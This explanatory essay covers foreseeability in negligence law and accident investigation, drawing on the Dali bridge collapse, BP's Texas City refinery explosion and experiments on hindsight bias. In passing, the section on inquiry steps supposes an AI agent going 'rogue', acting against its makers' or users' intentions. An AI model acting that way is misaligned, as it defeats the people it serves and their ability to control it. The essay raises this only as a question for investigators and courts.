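# Foreseeability and the Duty to Anticipate Harm in Complex Systems: How Courts and Accident Investigators Decide

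## What foreseeability means and who has to decide it

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk of that kind of harm beforehand. The concept belongs mainly to the law of negligence, under which people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Accident investigators also consider a version of foreseeability, but they use the answer differently. Foreseeability is difficult to judge when the harm comes from a refinery, an aircraft, a large computer program or an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human approval along the way), because many people built and ran the system and probably none of them understood all of it.

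On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power, propulsion and steering as it was leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six of the eight people working on it died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the first blackout to one signal wire. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a label wrapped too far along the wire's end had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal block. The wire came loose and a breaker opened. The steering pumps and the pump for the engine's cooling water stopped, and the main engine then shut down automatically.

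When people ask whether anyone could have seen an accident coming, they tend to combine two questions: whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether someone had a duty to look for it. A test based only on what the defendant actually saw would reward not looking. Courts therefore also use constructive knowledge, meaning what a person did not know but is treated as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it.

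The danger to the Key Bridge was clearly foreseeable, but it is much less clear that the Maryland Transportation Authority had a duty to guard against it. In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a way to calculate a bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike. It recommended then, and again in 2009, that owners run the calculation on their existing bridges, according to the NTSB. The Authority never did this for the Key Bridge, where it would have found a risk almost 30 times the AASHTO threshold. However, the bridge opened in 1977, and federal rules have required protective design only for new bridges, and only since 1994. The Authority maintained that the Dali alone was at fault, according to CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*.

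A ship's operator plainly has to maintain the ship's switchboard, but it is unclear whether ordinary care would have found the fault with the wire. The NTSB said only that infrared imaging "may have" identified it.

### The elements of negligence

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) lists five things a claimant must prove in American state courts. The first two are that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care (duty) and failed to provide it (breach). The next two are that this failure in fact caused the harm (factual causation) and that the harm is closely enough connected to the failure that the defendant should be liable for it (scope of liability, also called proximate cause or remoteness). The fifth is that the claimant suffered an injury. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and scope of liability, but the question is different for each.

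The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care to someone like the claimant. The best-known case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded, and the accident injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Justice Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Justice Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large and that a jury should decide how far liability extends.

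American courts have never fully settled the argument. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, while most states keep it there. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, whose survey Abungu relies on, found the states divided almost evenly over what has to be foreseeable. Some judges ask whether the harm was foreseeable, some whether harm to the particular plaintiff was, and some whether the risk was, while others refer to foreseeability in general. Readers of an American judgment on duty therefore have to check what "foreseeable" refers to.

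The jury usually decides breach by judging the defendant's conduct. Jurors consider how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's place, how bad it might have been, and what precautions were available. The exact injury that occurred hardly matters. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. By the same reasoning, if it was careless to run the Dali with a fuel pump that could not restart after a blackout, it was also careless on every voyage that ended safely.

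To decide scope of liability, the jury considers the injury that actually happened. It usually asks whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail here even when duty and breach are clear, because the injury was of an unexpected type, resulted from an unexpected chain of events, or happened to someone outside the range of people at risk.

Even a perfectly foreseeable harm may not lead to liability for negligence. Any port official could have predicted that a blocked shipping channel would cost local businesses money. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal judge James Bredar nevertheless dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss from the bridge collapse. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, claimants could recover such losses only if the accident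 had damaged their own property. Strict liability, by contrast, can hold a defendant liable without proof of carelessness.

### Courts and safety investigations

A court assigns responsibility between the parties in front of it. A safety investigation is an official inquiry meant to prevent similar accidents, and it produces a list of recommendations.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention governs accident investigation in civil aviation. It is a set of international standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, and its current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). Paragraph 3.1, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft quotes in full, makes "the prevention of accidents and incidents" the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Paragraph 5.4.1, which the aviation-safety library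 SKYbrary reproduces, keeps the investigation separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability.

The NTSB also investigates ship accidents, which Annex 13 does not cover. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being admitted as evidence or otherwise used in a civil action for damages over a matter that the report mentions.

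Investigators and courts focus on different causes because their purposes differ. The NTSB identified the loose wire as the probable cause of the collision. It also found that the bridge's lack of protection and the lack of any quick way to warn the workers contributed to the deaths. It sent recommendations to the maker of the terminal block, the shipyard, the Coast Guard and 30 bodies responsible for bridges across the country. It also sent one to the American National Standards Institute, which claimants seem very unlikely to sue over the Dali.

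In May 2026 prosecutors charged two companies of the Synergy group, which operated the Dali, and the ship's technical superintendent, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair. Their case concentrated on the crew's use of a flushing pump, a maintenance device with no backup and no automatic restart, to supply fuel to two generators. When the first blackout stopped the pump, the generators ran short of fuel and a second blackout followed. The same sequence had blacked out the ship in port the day before. With the proper pumps, prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, the ship would have regained power in time to pass under the bridge. Synergy rejects the charges and complained of "selective mischaracterisations" in Insurance Journal's *US Brings Criminal Charges Over Baltimore Bridge Crash; Ship Operator Objects* (2026). The NTSB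 also called the use of the pump inappropriate, but listed it among matters that did not cause the first blackout. The two accounts are compatible, because preventing another collision and proving a crime call for attention to different parts of the same sequence of events.

Investigators' vocabulary can mislead a court for the same reason. E&E News' *Federal probe faults ship's wire failure, lack of bridge reinforcement* quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy: "As with all accidents we investigate, this was preventable." A safety agency can reasonably believe that, but it made the judgment after finding the loose wire. It does not follow that a reasonable person would have recognised the risk on 25 March.

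The main reason for the separation is to encourage people to be candid with investigators. ICAO warns that people may stop volunteering information if it is later used in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings. SKYbrary gives credibility as another reason, since investigators lose it if they appear to have a stake in the outcome.

As a result, the parties must prove again, with their own experts, much of what a public agency has already established. The bar can be strict. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a helicopter case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, in which one side argued that the passages it relied on were purely factual. The judge still struck the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. The burden probably falls more heavily on claimants, who start out knowing less about the machine.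 In the Northern District of Illinois case *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), the plaintiffs wanted the jury to see the NTSB report, and General Electric and United Airlines moved to exclude it.

Investigators also face legal limits. Section 1154(b) covers suits for damages but not criminal cases, so the NTSB cannot promise a witness that an interview will have no legal consequences. Part of the case against Nair rests on statements to the NTSB, including a denial of knowing how the crew used the pump. Punishing an alleged lie is different from punishing candour, but a cautious lawyer may still advise the next superintendent to say nothing. The NTSB's safety recommendations are also not binding. AASHTO developed its 1991 calculation in response to an NTSB investigation of an earlier bridge collapse, the Sunshine Skyway in Florida. The calculation could have revealed the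 Key Bridge's weakness, but for 33 years no one was required to use it on that bridge.

A lawsuit may also end without a ruling on foreseeability. AP (2026) reported that Maryland settled with the ship's owner and operator for $2.25 billion in April 2026, and that the claims over the six deaths had settled by June. None of the civil settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing. The criminal trial is set for October 2027.

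### Why complex systems strain the test

A system is complex when it has many interacting parts and no single person can follow its behaviour. WorkBoat's *NTSB loose wire was root cause of Baltimore bridge collapse* quotes Homendy's description of the loose wire as "One wire, among thousands." The wire's effect depended on the rest of the system. The first blackout lasted 58 seconds because the crew had set certain breakers to manual; automatic mode would have cut it to 10. The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, against a limit of 45. Some of the ship's arrangements had looked acceptable in isolation. The automatic engine shutdown met the classification standards in force when the yard built the ship, and no regulation dealt with the breaker setting. The danger came from the combination of these conditions in a channel whose edge was only 200 feet from the pier.

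When someone drives drunk, one person creates the hazard (a condition that can lead to harm under some circumstances), and anyone can picture how the harm will follow. In a complex system, the relevant knowledge is scattered among builders, operators and owners, and so many sequences are possible that the one that happens will nearly always look like a freak accident. Yet the general outcome may be obvious. The Blue Nagoya, a ship about a tenth of the Dali's weight, had lost steering and struck the same pier decades earlier, in 1980 according to Marine Construction Magazine and in 1977 according to the NTSB. The 2024 accident had therefore happened before if it is described as a ship losing control and hitting the bridge, but not if it is described as a misplaced label that led to two blackouts. Abungu expects the same dispute over AI agents, with claimants describing the risk broadly and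 defendants pointing to the particular chain of events.

AI makes the problem harder because developers often cannot predict what a trained model will do. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee has asked how a "reasonable person" could foresee behaviour that the system's own builders could not. Abungu replies that developers choose this opacity, because architectures they cannot interpret perform better, and that courts should therefore make foreseeability easier to establish at the duty stage. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), MacKenzie, a retired judge, argues that courts need no new doctrine because they have long handled drug side effects and chemical exposures without fully understanding the mechanism. On this view, courts can keep asking what people knew, what they should have known and what precautions they could have taken.

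One weakness in Abungu's argument is that the transparent alternatives, such as decision trees and rule-based models, could not do most of what an AI agent does, so developers often had to choose between an opaque system and no system. The argument still has force because a developer who releases something unpredictable at least knows that it is unpredictable, and that knowledge affects how much testing reasonable care requires. MacKenzie is right that a court has to judge the human conduct, but the court must still decide how broadly to describe the risk, and in many cases that description will determine the outcome.

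### The order of an inquiry

The steps of an inquiry need to be taken in order, because someone who starts from the cause of an accident will tend to read old memos as warnings about it.

1. Establish what was known before the accident, and to whom. For the Dali that means the blackouts of 25 March, the Blue Nagoya and the advice of 1991 and 2009.
2. Guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known.
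3. Trace the causes, using one of the accident models that engineers have developed for the purpose, and follow them past the part that broke.
4. Where a system behaved in a way nobody expected, decide whether it went "rogue", acting against its makers' or users' intentions by its own doing, or whether there was a design error in what people had specified, built, trained or permitted it to do. The Dali's engine shut down exactly as configured. A safety investigation goes no further than this and turns to its recommendations.
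5. Apply the legal tests: how precisely the harm had to be foreseeable, how far the duty to look for it reached, and whether strict liability applies, in which case the claimant need not prove carelessness at all.

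## Establishing what was known before the accident

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 others. Operators were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. The 170-foot tower overflowed through its relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects emergency discharges, and liquid shot out of the drum's open stack. The vapour it gave off ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the nearest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

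The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that warning signs had been present for several years. That conclusion is too general to settle whether the accident was foreseeable. An inquiry also has to find out who received which warnings, because a warning in a logbook nobody reads is different from one in a manager's inbox.

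### Securing the records and building a timeline

Evidence starts to disappear as soon as an accident happens. The US Department of Energy requires its officials to decide "expeditiously" whether to appoint an investigation board, because delay puts the scene and the evidence at risk. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets out a four-step method in which investigators gather information before any analysis. It makes sense to start with records that are automatically overwritten or that someone has a motive to change, such as control-system data, phone records, email and shift logbooks.

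Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reached Texas City the next morning. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents, held 370 interviews and examined control-system data from five years of startups. They tested the tower's instruments in place, then took them apart in an outside workshop under a written protocol. Phone records contradicted some published accounts suggesting that calls had distracted the operator at the control board. The records showed only 15 calls in the last 3 hours and 20 minutes, 11 of them shorter than a minute, and people in a different building had made the calls described as distractions.

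The next step is to build a timeline with a date and a source for every entry. For Texas City, the investigators drew up two. One ran from the unit's shutdown to the explosion, and the other followed the organisation from the 1950s, when the blowdown system was installed. On an organisational timeline, the date that matters for foreseeability is when someone learned of an event, which may be long after it happened.

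The timeline should include precursor events, meaning earlier failures, alarms or near misses, at the same site or elsewhere, that resemble part of the later accident. In July 1994, operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales pumped liquid into a distillation tower for several hours with the outflow shut, while faulty instruments misled them. The Health and Safety Executive addressed the lessons to the British industry, including BP. Texas City has since become a precursor itself. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the agency's report on a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo listed Texas City among earlier "publicly investigated incidents".

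For each warning, the investigator records its wording, who received it and when, and what they did about it. Quoting a warning is safer than summarising it, because a summary written after an accident tends to match the accident more closely than the original warning did.

### Four grades of knowledge

Actual knowledge is what a particular person knew. The best proof is something that person wrote, signed or presented. A reply to an email is better evidence than a delivery record, which shows only that the message arrived. It also matters exactly what the person knew. Control-board operators at Texas City told investigators that they often filled the tower above the range of its level instrument because they feared that too little liquid would damage the furnace, but they apparently didn't know that this was dangerous.

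Scattered knowledge is information that an organisation held in pieces that nobody had put together. To prove it, an investigator has to produce the pieces and show that they were held separately, for instance in different departments' files. Whether a court will attribute the combined pieces to the organisation is a legal question, so the record should name who held each one.

Proving constructive knowledge requires showing that somebody should have made an inquiry and that the inquiry would have found the danger. The duty to inquire may come from a regulation, a company standard or an earlier accident. The most convincing way to show that the inquiry would have found the danger is to carry it out now, using only the information available then. The risk calculation for the Key Bridge is this kind of proof.

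A hazard was unknowable if nobody could have discovered it at the time. Proving this means searching the technical literature, other operators' accident records and the test methods then available. One well-publicised earlier case will usually defeat a claim that the hazard was unknowable.

### Reconstructing events from the position of the people involved

Actual knowledge is hard to establish because investigators already know the outcome, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, an effect confirmed by experiments. The human-factors researcher Dekker (2002) describes three ways investigators go wrong in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*.

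Investigators may pick fragments from a long record and join them into a theme. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators attributed the crew's errors to "hurry", citing remarks spread over more than half an hour. Investigators may also list what people could have done to avoid the accident, which does not explain why they did something else. Finally, they may judge people against rules and data they found afterwards. Dekker distinguishes data that was physically available from data that a busy person, with particular goals and expectations, could actually have observed.

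The second mistake was easy to make at Texas City. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report, Isomerization Unit Explosion Final Report* (2005), written by a company team, emphasised that following the startup procedure would have prevented the explosion. That is probably true, but control-system data showed that operators had departed from the procedure in similar ways in most startups of the previous five years, none of which had ended in an explosion.

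Dekker starts from the principle of "local rationality", meaning that what people do makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and limited resources. The evidence about the Texas City control room can illustrate the method's five steps.

1. Write down the sequence of events in the language of the people who did the work. Include changes in the equipment as well as actions, and note any moment when someone seems to have changed their mind. At Texas City a night-shift operator filled the tower to 99.9 percent of the level instrument's range, and the logbook entry read "Packed raff with raff" (raffinate is the liquid the tower separates). The day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. Writing "the crew lost situation awareness" at this stage would skip to a conclusion that nobody else could check.
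2. Divide the sequence into episodes if it is long, and explain where it begins. Dekker thinks that no accident has a true beginning, and suggests starting with the action close to the accident that set events in motion, then looking into its background. Here the episodes might be the night-time filling, the change of shift, the morning's filling and the overflow.
3. Find out how the situation looked during each episode. The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. During the morning its reading fell from 97 to 78 percent. At 1:04 p.m. that reading meant about 8 feet of liquid, but the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm stayed silent, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The control screen did not show the flow into the unit beside the flow out of it.
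4. Identify what people were trying to do, where their attention was and what knowledge they were using. The day operator expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. The operator also believed that a colleague had said, over the phone and radio, not to send the heavy liquid to storage because the tanks were full. The colleague remembered giving a different instruction, about the light liquid.
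5. Restate the account in general concepts, linking each one to the evidence. At Texas City, a faulty reading and a silent alarm confirmed a mistaken expectation. Put in this way, the case can be compared with Milford Haven or with an accident in another industry.

This evidence shows fairly well that the operator did not know the tower was overflowing. It does not show whether a careful operator would have compared the flow in with the flow out even though the procedure did not say to. Dekker concedes that any reconstruction is tentative. An investigator who assumes too firmly that everyone's conduct made sense to them may also miss the person who saw the danger and took a chance. The assumption is also less of an excuse for managers, who had months rather than minutes to think.

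### What BP and its managers knew

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board documented eight serious incidents at the blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004. In two the stack caught fire, and in the other six it released vapour that gathered at or near ground level and could have exploded. In February 1994 another tower in the same unit overfilled and sent a vapour cloud out of the stack. In May 1995 an operator left a valve open for more than 20 hours during a startup of the tower that later overflowed. In July 2000 a fire in the stack lasted through five 12-hour shifts, and managers did not investigate it.

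The Board gives inconsistent figures for how many of these incidents were investigated: none in the executive summary, three in a later chapter and two in an appendix. The case histories seem to explain the difference between the last two figures. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, carried out safety investigations of two releases in 1994 and an environmental investigation of the one in 1995. The executive summary is therefore wrong on this point, which is a good reason to use the case histories when grading what was known.

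The table below records some of the main warnings.

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What they did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | A tower overfills and vapour escapes from the stack | Amoco's investigators and the area superintendent | Called for reviews of the blowdown system, which nobody signed off as complete | Actual in 1994, scattered by 2005 |
| 1998 and 2000 | The stack catches fire | The crews on duty and site managers | Did not investigate or enter the fires in an incident database | Scattered |
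| 2000 to 2005 | Liquid rises above the level instrument's range in 15 of 19 startups, including the last | Operators, and the control system's memory | Never reported it; engineers and supervisors said they were unaware | Scattered |
| August 2002 | Reviewers report "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | The site director and London executives | Spent mainly on infrastructure such as docks and tanks | Actual |
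| September 2002 | A project team finds that nobody has done the unit's relief-valve study | The project team | Left the stack open to the air; nobody completed the study before the explosion | Actual as to the gap, constructive as to the danger |
| January 2005 | Consultants find "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Site leaders, then two BP vice-presidents | Accepted the findings and asked for more money in the 2006 budget | Actual |
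| 10 March 2005 | A work order records that the tower's level instrument needs repair | The managers who signed it | Put off the repair until after the startup | Actual |
| 15 March 2005 | A business plan predicts that the site will probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Site management | Went ahead with the startup eight days later | Actual |

Managers also knew that spending cuts had weakened the plant. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 percent. An internal analysis in 2002 found that capital spending at Texas City had fallen by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and that the plant's problems were "clearly linked" to reduced maintenance spending. In late 2004 BP's refining leadership asked for another 25 percent cut, and the head of the refinery got less than half of it reversed. The head of another BP refinery had considered the 1999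 cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, which is useful evidence of what someone in much the same position recognised at the time.

BP could fairly reply that these warnings were general. Nobody wrote that this tower would overflow, and a manager who expects a death somewhere on a 1,200-acre site has not foreseen a particular explosion. The evidence about the drum is more specific. A 1977 company standard called for replacing open stacks like this one whenever a unit was heavily modified. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar arrangement elsewhere in the refinery, but withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. Early in 2002 engineers asked whether to make a new flare line, which would burn off escaping gas, large enough to serve this unit too. The smaller line was $150,000 cheaper, and the refinery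 manager told them to "bank the savings". Managers therefore had actual knowledge that a safer design existed and that company policy favoured it.

The drum had been replaced with similar equipment in 1997. After the explosion, managers said the policy did not apply because this had been a "replacement in kind." The policy contained no such exemption, and investigators found no record that anyone had ever relied on one. The managers' explanation may be sincere, but it is not evidence of what anyone thought in 1997.

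The drum was too small for an overflowing tower, and the legal question is whether the refinery had constructive knowledge of this, meaning that it should have known. The refinery should have had the relief-valve study by 1993, and calculations made for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board after the explosion showed that the discharge system was undersized. However, the industry's design guide, from the American Petroleum Institute, did not list overfilling among its 16 causes of excess pressure. A study that followed the guide might have found the pipes too narrow and still missed the danger of a liquid overflow. A better argument rests on hazard analysis, the structured search for ways a system could cause harm. OSHA's rules required the refinery's analysts to consider earlier incidents with catastrophic potential, and the 1994 overfilling had happened in the same unit. The analysts left such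 incidents out of both their 1998 and 2003 analyses.

Knowledge of the danger to the trailers was scattered. In 2003, BP maintenance planners discussed by email whether to change where they put trailers, because company risk studies had shown that explosions could reach trailers in some parts of refineries. The Texas City study listed the site's 80 greatest risks, but none involved this unit.

The record should also include evidence that suggested the risk was falling. In 2004 the Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average. Three workers died there that year, but OSHA's rate does not count deaths. According to BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining, executives had considered intervening at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. They may well have believed that the refinery was getting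 safer.

Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, which a refinery can prevent while its pipes corrode. After a series of incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, both BP and the Health and Safety Executive concluded that preventing major accidents needed separate attention. In September 2004 a presentation to BP's refining leaders classed Texas City as high risk. BP's count of leaks and other losses of containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The executives knew that the injury rate was good, but the company had more than enough information to see that it was the wrong measure of major-accident risk.

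Almost everything about the Texas City accident could have been known beforehand. Nobody could have predicted the date, the misunderstanding about the storage tanks, or the idling pickup truck that probably ignited the vapour, but the underlying danger did not depend on any of these details.

### How the record can mislead

BP could not supply any document showing how the drum's designers had chosen its size. Missing records may have been lost or may never have existed, so an investigator should check whether anyone had a duty to keep them. OSHA's rules required the refinery to document the design of its relief systems, which makes the lack of records itself evidence of poor care.

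A surviving record may also be wrong. A trainee signed off steps in the startup procedure without knowing whether anyone had done them. In March 2004, relief valves sent vapour out of the drum's stack. The environmental records put the release at 4,015 pounds of hexane over 3.35 minutes, below the 5,000 pounds that BP would have had to report, but the unit's logbook gave the duration as 12 minutes. At the same steady rate, a 12-minute release would have been nearly three times the reporting threshold, a problem that only a comparison of the two records reveals.

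Investigators often depend on the people they are investigating for evidence. No central database covered all eight incidents at the drum, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pieced them together from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records. BP handed over the two most detailed reports, on the releases of 1994 and 1995, months after the rest. OSHA, whose enforcement the Board was also examining, did not provide the documents and interviews the Board had requested about inspectors' training. The limits on outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026 raise the same difficulty. Investigators can partly remedy this by logging every request and what came back, and by looking for copies held by contractors, unions, phone companies and fire departments.

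The hardest problem with relying on written records is that people can benefit from not writing things down. The evidence of actual knowledge at Texas City is strong largely because managers commissioned surveys and recorded alarming results. Managers who never asked would have left a less incriminating record. Staff already had reasons to keep quiet. BP's own investigators wrote after a fire in 2004 that "bad news is not encouraged", and the March 2005 business plan said that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

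Constructive knowledge corrects some of this, because the law treats a company as knowing what it would have learned from an inquiry it had a duty to make. It probably doesn't correct all of it, because a claimant can read a frank email aloud to a jury but needs experts to prove what a study that was never done would probably have found. When a dangerous plant has unusually few recorded problems, investigators should ask the staff what they used to write down and when they stopped.

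## Guarding against hindsight

A timeline like the one for Texas City sets out what people knew and when, but everyone who reads it already knows about the explosion. Hindsight bias makes the explosion look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know exactly how likely the bad result was. Suppose a manager accepts a 5 percent risk and a worker dies. If a reviewer now thinks the risk was plainly 40 percent, they may be showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who agrees that it was 5 percent and would have accepted it, but condemns the manager because the worker died, is showing outcome bias.

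### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the first experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible results as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage.

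In all 24 comparisons that Fischhoff made across four events, students who believed that a result had happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the average estimate for a British victory over the Gurkhas was 34 percent among students who read no ending and 57 percent among those who read that the British had won. The estimate for a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21 to 38 percent, among students who read a false ending in which the Gurkhas had won.

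Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know it, the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students had to guess how people who had never been told the outcome would answer, which is close to a juror's task, and the rise was 8.7 points.

The ending students read also changed which facts they thought were important. They rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 among students who had read that the British won and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." This change in perceived relevance may do more damage in an accident inquiry than the inflated probabilities,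 because investigators choose which documents matter before anyone estimates a risk.

Later research supports the existence of hindsight bias but suggests that the effect is modest. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes two meta-analyses, one of which found a small effect and the other a small to medium one. Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The two failures may come from a single project, since both also tested for depressive symptoms and their summaries are worded almost identically. These failures are a reason to doubt the size of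 the effect in Fischhoff's original design, but they don't outweigh the much larger literature.

### The Duluth flood experiment

Even a modest bias can change many verdicts when the evidence is close to the legal threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a 30-minute recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could catch under the bridge and dam the river, but an operator on duty could prevent a flood by raising the bridge.

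The foresight group listened to a planning hearing and had to decide whether the city should hire a winter operator. The hindsight group listened to a trial in which the city had already decided against an operator. In the first winter, a barge broke loose and jammed under the bridge with the ice, causing a flood that damaged a bakery, and the bakery's owner sued.

Both groups heard nearly the same testimony from six witnesses. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose during winter in ten years, while a retired inspector claimed it had happened four or five times in forty.

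Both groups also applied the same cost-benefit test for reasonable care. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The judge told the trial group to estimate that chance from the information available when the city made its decision.

In the foresight group, 24 percent (6 of 25) thought the city should hire the operator. In the hindsight group, 57.7 percent (15 of 26) held the city liable for not doing so. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and instructed them to think of other ways events could have gone. In that group, 56 percent (14 of 25) still found the city liable.

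The groups were small, and the students decided alone, without deliberating as a jury would or being instructed on the burden of proof. A trial, unlike a planning hearing, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the trial groups also gave higher probabilities of a flood. That reply is weaker than it seems, because the students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10 percent to match it. Whichever explanation is right, it makes little difference to the city.

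Judges are also susceptible to hindsight bias. *Inside the Judicial Mind* reports that it significantly affected the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan that found the same effect in judges' assessments of negligence.

### How much weight an alarm deserves

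Suppose a high-level alarm sounded shortly before a tank overflowed, and the same alarm had sounded 199 other times that year without an accident. An investigator who starts from the overflow sees that the alarm preceded the only accident on record. But the operator who heard it needed to know how often the alarm was followed by an overflow, which was once in 200 times, or 0.5 percent.

The alarm did carry some information. If the plant runs 730 shifts a year and the alarm never sounded twice in one shift, the chance of an overflow in a shift picked at random was 1 in 730, or about 0.14 percent. Hearing the alarm made an overflow about 3.7 times as likely. Statisticians get the same answer from the likelihood ratio, which is the share of accident shifts with an alarm divided by the share of accident-free shifts with one:

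(1 ÷ 1) / (199 ÷ 729) ≈ 3.7

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 729 by this ratio gives 1 to 199, again a probability of 0.5 percent. That figure is probably too high, since investigators looked at this year only because it contained an accident. If the previous nine years each had 200 alarms and no overflow, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000.

Whether 0.5 percent should have worried anyone depends on what responding to the alarm required. Shutting down the plant 200 times a year to prevent one overflow might be unreasonable. Having someone spend five minutes checking a second gauge after each alarm would take less than 17 hours a year, which is very little if an overflow could kill people.

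Several findings would give the alarm more weight:

- **A second sign.** Suppose the flow out of the tank had also stopped, and this had happened during only five of the harmless alarms. The two signs together preceded an overflow once in six times, or 17 percent.
- **Near misses among the harmless alarms.** If operators had found the tank dangerously full on 20 of the 199 occasions and drained it in time, the alarm indicated a real hazard 21 times in 200.
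- **An unusual alarm.** If the alarm normally stopped within seconds but this time lasted an hour, the investigator should compare it only with other long alarms.

The 199 harmless alarms help to excuse an operator who had learned to ignore the sound, but they count against a manager who knew about them and left the alarm as it was. At Texas City, liquid had risen above the level instrument's range in 14 earlier startups without an explosion. The day operator therefore had little reason to expect a disaster that morning, but anyone reviewing those startups had a very good reason to ask how operators could tell when the tower was full.

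### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't reduce it. Warnings had no benefit in the Duluth experiment, and Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that they have "no discernible effect".

The most direct remedy is to have someone judge the decision without knowing the outcome. Gordon describes a training exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets receive lightly disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Year after year, they fail to predict the attack. Gordon heard this from former intelligence officers, so the evidence is anecdotal, but an accident inquiry could copy the method by giving engineers from another company the plant's file as it stood the day before the accident and asking what they would do. Whoever assembles the file will still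 know the outcome and might include an ominous memo but leave out 50 routine ones, so handing over everything from a fixed period is safer.

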